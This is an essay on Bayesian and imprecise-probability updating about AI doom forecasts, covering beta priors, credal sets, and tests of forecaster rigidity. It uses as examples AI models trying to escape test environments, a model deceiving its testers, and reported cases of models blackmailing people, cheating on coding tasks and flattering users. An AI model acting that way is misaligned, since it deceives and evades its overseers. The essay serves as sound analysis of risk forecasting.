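Two forecasters can both put the chance of doom at 1% and still respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose the first thinks there is a 1% chance that AI systems naturally become hostile as they get more capable, and that doom is certain if they do and impossible if they don't. The second thinks the chance of doom is 1% either way. A study then finds a result that is ten times as probable if AI systems naturally become hostile as if they don't. The first forecaster's odds of doom rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. The second stays at 1%, and would do so even if he became certain that the systems were hostile.

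Pessimists also differ in how far the evidence would move them. Someone who is 99% sure of doom because of a single theory of how AI systems develop would drop to 91% after seeing evidence ten times as likely if that theory is false as if it is true. Someone whose 99.99% rests on four independent routes to doom, each 90% likely, would still be 99.9% sure if researchers completely closed off one of them.

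Statisticians can describe stubbornness with a separate number. Since extinction can't happen repeatedly, consider how often new AI models try to escape from their test environments. A forecaster may be unsure of the true rate, in which case, as in Vallinder's treatment of the coin, her credence that the next model will try is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A convenient way to assign the weights is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works like the imaginary coin tosses in Joyce's example, with a imaginary models that tried to escape and b that didn't. After she observes n real models, of which h try to escape, her credence for the next one is:

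(a + h) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 99) and Beta(100, 9900) both start at 1%. The table compares them with a forecaster who starts at 50%.

| Starting distribution | Starting credence | After 10 attempts in 10 models | After 100 attempts in 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Beta(100, 9900) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 50% | 50.05% | 46.4% |

The ratio of a to b sets the starting credence, and their sum sets how much data it takes to move it. The forecaster at 50% hardly reacts to ten attempts in a row, even though 50% is not an extreme credence. Forecasters with a large sum do eventually approach the true rate. If that rate is 10%, the second forecaster reaches about 9.2% after 100,000 models, but there may never be that many to observe.

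The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability's stability under new information its resilience. Joyce connects this with the weight of a person's evidence, meaning how much there is rather than which way it points. A forecaster who has studied 10,000 models and seen 100 try to escape should change her probability very little after studying ten more, because they add little to what she knows. But someone with no evidence could also start with Beta(100, 9900), and his credence would be just as resilient as hers.

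### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues offer the best reason to think that few forecasters should be so far out in the first place. An expert's figure for a catastrophe X assumes that the expert's argument is sound. If A means that it is, the probability we want is:

p(X) = p(X | A) × p(A) + p(X | not-A) × p(not-A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw.

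The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis of a particle collider put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, but the argument took about 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. That collider had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the argument about cosmic rays. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, a level at which the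 chance of a mistake is practically all that matters.

For very high estimates, the correction also has a large effect on how their holders learn. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that makes doom 99.99% likely. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case she would put doom at 30%. Her credence should be:

0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

She now needs a Bayes factor of about 13 to reach even odds, compared with almost 10,000 before. If she sees the reassuring behaviour that a doomed world would show 30% of the time, she falls from 93% to 80%. Without the correction, she would have fallen from 99.99% to 99.97%. The same evidence also raises the chance that her argument is flawed from 10% to about 23%.

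Ord and colleagues concede that probably nobody has accurate values for the chance of a flaw or for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. They also accept that their paper might be mistaken, but think this makes little difference. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the other 10% would raise our estimate to about one in ten million.

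A forecaster can fairly resist the correction if she has a second, independent argument. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay, that any which didn't decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. If the forecaster at 93% found a second argument for doom, independent of the first and equally strong, with the same 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1% and her credence would rise to 99.3%. She would need about four such arguments to get back to roughly 99.98%.

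## How bounded ranges move, and all the belief states side by side

Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe between 10% and 90% can learn from evidence much as someone with a single probability does. Suppose a test result is 10 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds at the bottom of her range go from 1:9 to 10:9, and the odds at the top go from 9:1 to 90:1, so [0.1, 0.9] becomes [0.526, 0.989]. Before the test she had no view on whether catastrophe was more likely than not, and now she thinks it is. An equally strong result against catastrophe would have moved her range to [0.011, 0.474].

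On the log-odds line, her range of belief ran from −0.95 to 0.95 and now runs from 0.05 to 1.95. Every member of the set moved right by 1, so the range kept the same width.

Seamus Bradley, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, gives a formula that shows which sets can move. If the evidence has probability p₁ given doom and p₂ given no doom, a member that starts at p ends at:

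new credence = p₁p / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)p)

The new credence rises smoothly with the old one, so the lowest and highest members of a range are still the lowest and highest after the update. Bradley uses the formula to show that a range from 0 to 1 stays the same. But if p₁ and p₂ are different and neither is zero, 0 and 1 are the only values the formula doesn't change, so both ends of a range that stops short of 0 and 1 will move. Many credal sets have ranges like this. Bradley suggests that sets of probabilities may relate to ordinary Bayesian belief as relativity does to Newtonian mechanics, with almost the same results except in extreme situations.

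### Ranges that get wider

As evidence moves a range, its width stays the same only in log-odds. When [0.1, 0.9] moves to [0.526, 0.989], it shrinks from 80 percentage points to 46. A range with a fixed width in log-odds is widest in percentage points when it is centred on even odds. The range from 10 to 90% is centred there, so any evidence that moves it also narrows it.

Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose someone thinks doom is unlikely but can't say how unlikely, so her range is [0.001, 0.1]. Evidence that favours doom by a factor of 10 turns it into [0.0099, 0.526], which is more than five times as wide. Every probability in her set has been updated by the same factor, though the wider range may make her look more confused. Her range would be widest, at [0.087, 0.913], if the total factor reached about 95. Beyond that it would narrow again, reaching [0.909, 0.999] at a total factor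 of 10,000.

The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence someone has. Peter Walley tentatively suggested using width to measure evidence, but Bradley objects that two equally reliable witnesses may contradict each other. Someone who starts at [0.1, 0.9] and sees two tenfold results in opposite directions ends at [0.1, 0.9], though she now has more evidence.

A narrow range can also contain a large disagreement. Evidence that favors doom by a factor of 1,000 moves the range [0.1, 0.9] to [0.991, 0.9999], which is less than one percentage point wide. But the chance of avoiding doom is about 80 times higher at the lower end than at the upper end, and that could matter to someone deciding whether a last precaution is worth taking.

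### When the members disagree about the evidence

Evidence shifts the whole range by the same amount in log-odds only if every probability function in a person's set gives that evidence the same Bayes factor. Suppose a lab catches its newest model deceiving the people testing it. Under some of the functions, this is ten times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. Under others, it mainly shows that the testers are good at their job, and is three times more likely if doom isn't coming. The Bayes factors for doom then run from 1/3 to 10.

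If her set includes both opinions at every starting credence from 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest odds fall from 1:9 to 1:27 and the highest rise from 9:1 to 90:1. Her range becomes [0.036, 0.989]. The segment has stretched by about one and a half steps, and she can't say whether the news was good or bad. After three independent reports of this kind, with the same two interpretations at every starting credence, her range would be [0.004, 0.9999]. Someone whose set always includes opposing interpretations of the evidence can get steadily closer to the vacuous set as reports come in.

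Disagreement only about how strong the evidence is causes less of a problem. If the members' factors ran from 2 to 10, her range would go from [0.1, 0.9] to [0.182, 0.989]. It would still be wider in log-odds, but both ends would have moved towards doom.

Dilation, which widened the chance of heads in the example of the boxer and the wrestler, can also affect forecasts about AI. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a lab will build superintelligence by 2100 and 60% sure that nobody will have solved alignment by then, but has no opinion about how the two are related. The probability that both happen could be anything from 30% to 60%. If she learns that a lab has built superintelligence, her credence that alignment is unsolved widens from 60% to a range from 43% (0.3 / 0.7) to 86% (0.6 / 0.7). If she learns that nobody has built it, the range is 0% to 100%.

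The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows a problem with credal sets, because someone who knows that her credence will be a wide range whatever she learns should apparently have that range already. The encyclopedia replies that her later range leaves out information. In White's example, two possible discoveries lead to the same range but to different sets of probability functions, and each function, taken separately, updates sensibly. This reply seems right, but it won't much help someone who wants to use her credence to make a decision.

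### Why it isn't enough to bound the starting range

Bounded ranges run into a worse problem when the question is about a rate, such as how often a coin lands heads. The range of credences in the vacuous set for Joyce's coin didn't change after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Joyce mentioned, but didn't endorse, a possible repair that keeps only the members whose starting credence in heads lies strictly between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and which give some probability to every interval of possible biases. No member would then start out nearly certain of heads or tails, and none would rule out the coin's true bias.

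Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. His Theorem 1 shows that for any number of tosses, any number of heads among them, and any value between the two limits, some permitted member will have exactly that value as its credence in heads after those tosses.

The proof uses beta distributions with a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails. Suppose we want a member that is still at 0.8 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. It must satisfy:

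(a + 500) / (a + b + 1,000) = 0.8

This rearranges to a = 4b + 1,500. If b is small, the extra 1,500 imaginary heads put the member's starting credence above the 0.9 limit. As b grows, the 1,500 matters less, and the starting credence falls toward 0.8. For example, a member with 500 imaginary tails and 3,500 imaginary heads starts at 0.875, which is allowed, and ends at 4,000 / 5,000, or exactly 0.8.

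For a million tosses, half of them heads, we can multiply every number by a thousand. A member with 3.5 million imaginary heads and 500,000 imaginary tails also goes from 0.875 to 0.8. The same method works for any value between the limits, though values near the edge need more imaginary tosses. A member that ends at 0.899 after the first thousand tosses needs about 400,000 imaginary ones. Beta distributions also give some probability to every interval of biases, so they meet Joyce's second condition.

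The old interval therefore always lies inside the new one, so evidence can widen it but never narrow it. If all 1,000 tosses landed heads, the members most responsive to evidence would go almost to 1, but others would remain just above 0.1, and the person's range would widen from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.1, 1). Vallinder concludes that Joyce's restrictions solve the problem of vacuousness but not the problem of inertia.

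Any single beta distribution would still get close to the true bias with enough tosses. The member with 3,500 imaginary heads and 500 imaginary tails, for example, would have a mean of 0.501 after a million real tosses, half of them heads.

Vallinder thinks stubborn priors are a bigger problem for credal sets than for sharp credences. A permissive Bayesian is allowed to adopt a stubborn prior but doesn't have to, while someone who must include every probability function compatible with her evidence has to include the stubborn ones. He grants part of the possible reply that stubborn priors are just as bad for people with sharp credences, and that the problem is therefore the standard that permits such priors.

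Vallinder also suggests that a set would learn if it consisted of every beta distribution in which neither a nor b is more than m times the other, for some fixed m. This seems to be a slip, because the condition limits only the ratio of a to b. That ratio settles only the starting credence, so his own proof still applies. With m = 9, for example, the set includes the member with 3,500 imaginary heads and 500 imaginary tails, and also the member with a thousand times as many of each. To get the set to learn, we have to limit the sum of a and b.

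### Limiting how stubborn a member can be

Walley's imprecise beta model does exactly this. It is the two-outcome case of a method that Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed for making predictions with no prior information. Every member has the same total number of imaginary tosses, called s, and the members divide this total between heads and tails in every possible way. (The numbers needn't be whole.) Before any real tosses, the credence in heads runs from 0 to 1, so the person is completely undecided about the first toss. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the range after n tosses, of which h landed heads:

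lowest credence = h / (n + s)

highest credence = (h + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2 and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is 500/1,002 to 502/1,002, or 0.499 to 0.501. Although this person began with a wider range than Joyce's repair would allow, she has learned almost everything there was to learn.

Her range for the first toss is the same as the vacuous set's, but hers can shrink because the members of her set have different Bayes factors, and this time the differences narrow the range. When a toss lands heads, a member's odds on heads for the next toss rise from a/b to (a + 1)/b, a Bayes factor of 1 + 1/a. A member with 1.998 imaginary heads starts at 0.999 and has a factor of only 1.5. A member with one imaginary head starts at 0.5 and has a factor of 2. A member with 0.002 imaginary heads starts at 0.001 and has a factor of 501, which takes it to 0.334. The members that gave heads the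 lowest probability move furthest, and after a single head none of them is below 1/3.

The factors have to grow without limit for this to happen. If every factor were at most 500, for example, some members would still have probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, so the range would still start at 0. A vacuous set about AI catastrophe could narrow in the same way only if its most sceptical members had enormous Bayes factors for the evidence. To reach even odds after an alarming test result, a member that starts at one in a billion would need a Bayes factor of about a billion, and it is hard to see why anyone would include that member and leave out an equally sceptical one with a factor of 10.

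The person with the imprecise beta model has no idea which way the coin will land, but she does expect its tosses to resemble one another. With s = 2, the first two tosses have at most a 1/3 chance of landing differently under each member of her set, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin. She can learn because of this expectation, which is the prior view about the tosses that Joyce's ignorant person lacked.

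Somebody still has to choose s, the number of tosses needed to halve the width of the range. Bernard says we can think of it as a number of unseen extra observations, and he suggests 1 or 2. If s is close to 0, one head makes the person almost sure that the coin always lands heads. If s grows without limit, Bernard says, "You never learn anything!" Even with s = 10,000, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would leave her range at 0.045 to 0.955.

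No fact about the coin determines the right s, so choosing one loses some of the neutrality that made the vacuous set attractive. But unlike a single prior, the model gives the same range for an outcome however we classify the others. Walley's standard example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Suppose the first six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the chance that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, however we classify the other colours. A person who starts by treating all proportions of the colours as equally likely gets 25% if she distinguishes only "red" and "not red", but about 12% if she distinguishes eleven colours.

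### Observations that might be mistaken

The imprecise beta model assumes that we always see correctly how the coin landed. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues show in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) that the model stops learning if there is any chance of error. Their main example is a medical test that sometimes misses an illness and sometimes reports one that isn't there. If both kinds of error are possible, the model's range for the probability that the next patient is ill still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of test results.

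The same would happen if we used the model to estimate how often new AI systems try to escape from their test environments. Suppose an automated monitor raises a false alarm once in a million tests and misses an attempt equally rarely. One member of the set starts with a probability of one in a trillion that a given system will try to escape. When the monitor reports an attempt, a false alarm is still about a million times more likely than a real attempt under this member, and its probability that the next system will try stays below one in a million. A second report would have more effect, but the set also contains members whose probabilities would stay close to zero after both. If the monitor never made a mistake, a single report would raise every member's probability for the next system to at least 1/3.

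An error rate of one in a million would hardly affect the conclusions of a person with a single ordinary prior. Piatti and colleagues trace the problem to the "extreme, almost-deterministic" priors in the set, which can't be removed without giving up the complete lack of opinion about the next case. They recommend looking for states of belief that are very weak but stop short of a complete lack of opinion.

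A simple version would keep s = 2 and require at least 0.1 imaginary cases on each side. The starting range would then be 5% to 95%, and evidence from an imperfect monitor could move it. This combines Joyce's limit on where members of the set start with Walley's limit on how strongly they resist evidence. Both limits seem sensible for AI catastrophe, since people will have to judge the risk from audits, incidents and experiments, all of which can mislead.

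### The belief states compared

The table shows how various sharp credences and ranges respond to three pieces of evidence about a single claim, such as that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. It assumes that each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factor for every member of a set.

| Starting belief | Factor of 10 for doom | Factor of 10 against doom | Factor of 1,000 for doom |
|---|---|---|---|
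| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.024 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | [0.526, 0.989] | [0.011, 0.474] | [0.991, 0.9999] |
| [0.001, 0.999] | [0.0099, 0.9999] | [0.0001, 0.990] | [0.500, 0.999999] |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Three of the beliefs never change in response to evidence: a credence of 0, a credence of 1 and the vacuous set. A credence of 0.999 does change, and so does the nearly vacuous range [0.001, 0.999]. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure of doom is therefore more like someone who holds that range than someone who holds the vacuous set, even if she and the holder of the vacuous set look equally unmovable.

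The two are closely related, because the bottom of the range moves exactly like a sceptic at 0.1% and the top exactly like a pessimist at 99.9%. If tenfold results in favour of doom keep arriving, the range narrows from 99.8 points to 99.0, 90.9, 50.0 and 9.1 over the first four results. These widths match the percentage credences of the forecaster who started at 99.9% and saw four reassuring results, so the range too seems hardly to react at first.

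Exact certainty therefore corresponds to the exactly vacuous set, and near-certainty to the nearly vacuous one. Adding nines makes both near-certainty and the nearly vacuous set harder to move, at the same rate, but no finite number of nines makes either immovable. It takes six tenfold results to bring a forecaster at 99.9999% down to even odds, and six to bring the bottom of the range [0.000001, 0.999999] up to even odds.

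The two need similar amounts of evidence, but it affects them differently. A Bayes factor of 1,000 against doom takes the forecaster at 99.9% down to about 50%, so she loses her firm opinion. A factor just as large, in either direction, gives the person at [0.001, 0.999] her first opinion about whether doom is more likely than not. Until then, she is like a committee that can act only by unanimous vote, where the last member to agree is always the extreme forecaster on the side the evidence goes against.

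## How to tell a rigid forecaster from a rightly confident one

A forecaster who says 99.9% this year and 99.9% next year may be ignoring the evidence, or she may have seen none that should change her estimate. Even a perfectly open-minded person at 99.9% should expect her estimate to stay roughly the same, so an unchanged estimate alone doesn't show that she is rigid.

### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

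Before a test, a forecaster can work out which credences she might hold after it. If X is the claim and E is one of the possible results, her present credence must be the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

p(X) = p(X | E) × p(E) + p(X | not-E) × p(not-E)

Suppose a forecaster is 99.9% sure of doom, and a lab is about to run a test that gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if AI is safe and 9% of the time if doom is coming. She should expect a reassuring result with a probability of about 9%. That result would lower her probability of doom to 99.01%, a fall of 0.89 points. Any other result would raise it to 99.989%, a rise of 0.089 points. The rise is ten times as likely as the fall and a tenth as large, so her expected change is zero.

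This applies to Yampolskiy's habit of adding nines. If he expects only to gain nines, he should have added them already. Someone at 99.99% can coherently think there is a 90% chance that next year's conversations will take him to 99.999%, but he must then think that the other 10% of the time he will drop, on average, to about 99.91%, losing nearly a whole nine.

### One chance in 500

The same balance limits the probability, q, that she can give to her credence in doom ever falling to 0.5. If it does fall that far, she will give safety a 50% chance, so this route alone contributes q × 0.5 to her current probability of safety. That probability is only 0.001 in total, so q can be at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

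Someone who starts at probability p can give a probability of at most (1 − p) / (1 − c) that their estimate will ever fall as low as c.

| Starting credence | Ever falls to 0.9 | Ever falls to 0.5 | Ever falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | at most 1 in 10 | at most 1 in 50 | at most 1 in 90 |
| 0.999 | at most 1 in 100 | at most 1 in 500 | at most 1 in 900 |
| 0.9999 | at most 1 in 1,000 | at most 1 in 5,000 | at most 1 in 9,000 |

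A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 faces the same limits in the other direction. In the simplest case, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) mention in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, someone who thinks an event is 5% likely can expect at most a 5% chance of becoming certain that it will happen.

A forecaster can be completely open to evidence and still see only a 1 in 500 chance that her probability of catastrophe will ever fall to 50%. Suppose she gives AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe, and is sure that if it is safe, the evidence will eventually bring her down to 50%. Safe worlds then contribute 1 in 1,000 to the chance of such a fall, and doomed worlds with misleading evidence contribute another 1 in 1,000. The total is 1 in 500, so she is 99.8% confident that the fall won't happen, even though she is sure the evidence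 would correct her if she were wrong.

Some forecasters do violate the limit. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9%, but also sees a 5% chance that alignment research will bring her to even odds within two years, has contradicted herself, because the second estimate means her current probability can be at most 97.5%.

Frequent small changes also count against her, because the limit applies again each time she returns to 99.9%. A fall from there to 99% should have at most a 1 in 10 chance, so three such falls with full recoveries in between should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone who swings between 99% and 99.9% with each month's news is almost certainly overreacting, although a change of 0.9 points would be unremarkable near 50%.

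### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin turned the balance into a general test of whether people update well, which can be used without knowing what the evidence was or what it should have meant. They measure a person's movement by adding up the squared changes in her credence, p, and her uncertainty by p(1 − p), the same quantity that gave the slope in the arithmetic of near-certainty. On average, her movement should equal the fall in her uncertainty.

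The proof takes one line of algebra. If her credence goes from p to r, then:

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty. On the right, r equals p on average, so p − r averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

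If a question eventually gets a definite answer, no uncertainty remains, and the expected movement equals the initial p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for someone who starts at 50% and about 0.001 for someone who starts at 99.9%, so by this measure we should expect about 250 times as much movement from the first person, even when both update correctly. If the question never gets an answer, the expected movement is smaller.

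### Why one person's stillness proves nothing

An average of 0.001 can come from a great many people who hardly change their forecasts and a few who change them a lot. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances a little, and a gaffe reduces them to zero.

A pessimist about AI could be in the same position. Suppose she gives a 0.1% chance that somebody will find a reliable way to control superintelligence, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects doom otherwise. Each year without a discovery raises her credence in doom by about 0.01 percentage points, while a discovery would take it to zero. In 999 cases out of 1,000, her total movement over the decade, measured as the sum of the squared changes in her credence, is about one ten-millionth. In the remaining case it is nearly 1. Anyone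 who watched her through ten years without a discovery would probably conclude that nothing could change her mind.

Only a large set of questions can show that a forecaster's beliefs move too little. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, the combined movement on 200 independent questions that all start at 50% should be about 50, with a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. With 20 questions the formula gives no lower limit, so a forecaster who never changed a forecast would pass. It takes just over 100 questions for such a forecaster to fail, or about 30,000 if the questions all start at 99.9%.

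They call these limits very conservative and prefer a sharper test based on averages, but they recommend it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A dozen questions that start at 50% should produce that much, but it would take about 3,000 questions that start at 99.9%. Polling thousands of people about AI doom wouldn't replace those questions, because everyone polled would be reacting to the same news about the same question.

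The practical alternative is to look at how a forecaster behaves on other subjects. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts that more than 3,000 people made on nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, so on average these people were too jumpy rather than too rigid. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so the habit seems to be a personal trait.

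That average may hide rigidity where it does the most harm. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who does both could end up with about the right total movement even if she overreacted to headlines and barely responded to the one result that should have changed her view.

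### Forecasts written before the result

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anybody with the same records could check his figure. We have no record of past superintelligences to check a P(doom) of 99.9% against, but we can check whether a forecaster does what she said she would do.

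We choose an event that will soon be settled and ask the forecaster in advance what her P(doom) will be if it happens and what it will be if it doesn't. Once the result is known, we compare her new P(doom) with the one she gave for that outcome. Unlike the movement test, this can work with one person and one question. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such conditional forecasts from AI risk forecasters.

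Suppose our forecaster at 99.9% writes that a reassuring audit would take her to 99.0%. The audit is reassuring, and she reports 99.5%. She has moved 44% of the promised distance in percentage points but 70% of it in log-odds, so whoever runs the test should choose a scale beforehand. If she still reports 99.9%, she has not moved on either scale, and it is fair to ask why.

She may have a good answer, such as having since learned that the audit was badly run. But she now has to point to something she didn't know when she wrote the forecast, which is much harder than explaining afterwards why the result never mattered.

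She can also guarantee that she passes the test by writing 99.9% for both outcomes. But she has then said publicly that this audit provides no evidence about doom, and other people can judge whether that is plausible. If she gives the same answer for every audit, experiment and incident that anyone proposes, the problem is in how she reads evidence, and it was there before any result came in.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

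The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran this kind of comparison on political experts during an almost 20-year study of their forecasts. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) describes tracking experts' reactions in real time when events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. He borrowed the terms "hedgehogs" and "foxes" from Isaiah Berlin for experts who apply one big idea to everything and those who combine many smaller ones.

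*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, on Jason Collins's blog, notes that few of the experts considered, without prompting, how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was wrong, and no Bayes factor can be worked out without that. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, gives the results as a share of the movement the theorem prescribed:

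| | After a correct forecast | After a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 60% | 59% |
| Hedgehogs | 80% | 19% |

Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. Foxes also updated too little, but about equally in both directions, which is much less harmful. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox both start at even odds on a theory, then see five results that favour it by a factor of 10 and five that count against it by the same factor. The evidence cancels out, so both should end at 50%. If we treat Tetlock's percentages as shares of each step in log-odds, which is a simplification, the fox ends at about 53%. The hedgehog gains 0.61 of a step from each pair of opposing results and ends at 99.9%.

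So rigid updating can produce an extreme credence, even in someone who began with an open mind. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were also more likely than foxes to give probabilities of 0% or 100%. This is some reason to be suspicious of extreme forecasters in general, but it doesn't show that any particular one is rigid. The evidence also comes from political experts who, as noted on Collins's blog, were filling in surveys with little at stake.

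Experts who had been wrong said that the timing was off, that the predicted event had nearly happened, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake by erring on the side of caution. Any of these can be true. Collins's blog reports that the experts commonly excused their own near misses, but almost none of them excused those of people who had predicted the opposite. A forecaster whose date for superintelligence passes without it arriving could fairly say that only the timing was wrong, provided she had said beforehand how much of her P(doom) depended on the date.

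### How the vacuous set passes

Someone whose credences for doom fill the whole range from 0 to 1 will pass all of these tests. If asked what her range will be after a reassuring audit or an alarming one, she correctly predicts "0 to 1" in both cases. For each credence in her set, the expected increases and decreases balance. The tests can't show that she overreacts, since her range never moves, or that she underreacts, since she never said it would.

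A person who is certain of doom passes in the same way. She writes "1" for every outcome, so her uncertainty and movement are both zero. Unlike the holder of the vacuous set, who ruled nothing out, she can still be proved wrong if superintelligence arrives and people survive it.

All these tests check whether people do what they committed to, so someone who makes no commitments can't fail them. To find out whether a forecaster can learn, we also need to see how far apart her conditional forecasts are. By that standard, a forecaster who writes "99.0% if the audit is clean, 99.99% if it isn't" does better than either of these two, although she sounds almost as immovable.

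A forecaster who holds the vacuous set may still make predictions about related questions. If every member of her set gives an alarming test result a 50% chance given doom and a 5% chance otherwise, she is predicting that its overall chance lies between 5% and 50%. If nearly all of a long run of similar tests came out alarming, the results would count against that prediction but would not change her range for doom.

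### Is near-certain doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. The three wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, in reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how AI systems learn is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about today's systems. They don't ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists.

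Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from today's systems in an online appendix to their book, listing models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and drove some of them to delusion. They say this is just what one would expect if training gives AI "alien drives". They also say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendliness, because developers trained the models until they talked that way.

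Barnett and colleagues object that this explains everything after the fact. A forecaster can legitimately give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, but only within limits. If incidents like these had a 95% chance of occurring under the alien-drives theory and a 50% chance otherwise, seeing them would raise a credence in the theory from 50% to 66%, and not seeing them would lower it to 9%. Anyone who expected the incidents and treats them as support must accept that their absence would have lowered the credence by more than their occurrence raised it. If Yudkowsky and Soares had written down such numbers in, say, 2020, there would be much less to argue about.

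The reply from Barnett and colleagues has a similar weakness. They say that every item on the list is human behaviour, and so fits a theory of "human drives" better. But people have written about nearly everything people do, both kind and malicious, so a model trained on that writing could do almost any of it and the theory would still fit. They do discuss one kind of alien behaviour, which models show when users give them strange inputs designed to break their restraints. They set it aside because they see no reason to expect superintelligent systems to face such inputs.

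Their best argument is about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. She might be planning to poison the office, and a poisoner would bring cookies too, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence. This is right about the coworker, but we trust her because very few coworkers are poisoners. The cookies are almost no evidence either way, since both kinds of person would bring them. The two sides disagree about how common the equivalent of poisoners is among AIs, so the example shows that their dispute is mostly over starting credences.

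A pessimist can also reply that evidence only tests theories against each other. A prediction of general, goal-directed AI can be tested against the view that machines would remain narrow tools, but not against the view of an optimist who predicted the same machines and thought they would turn out kind. If the pessimist and the optimist gave the same probability to everything seen so far, the evidence favors neither, and the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both. This doesn't excuse vagueness, though. A theory that spreads its probability evenly over ten possible results gives only 10% to the one that occurs, so that result favors a theory that gave it 80% by a factor of 8.

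One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to its demand for empirical evidence, saying that an argument can be good without any. That is fair, and a claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. But a forecaster who relies on argument alone has to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake, which makes a forecast of 99.9% very hard to defend.

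### The same charge against the sceptics, and what would move each side

A forecaster who puts the risk near zero is at least as hard to test. Years without a catastrophe fit his forecast, and he can attribute each alarming incident to hype or bad engineering. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) gives an example from the 1980s, when liberals were sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse fit neither view, and both sides explained them away. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure".

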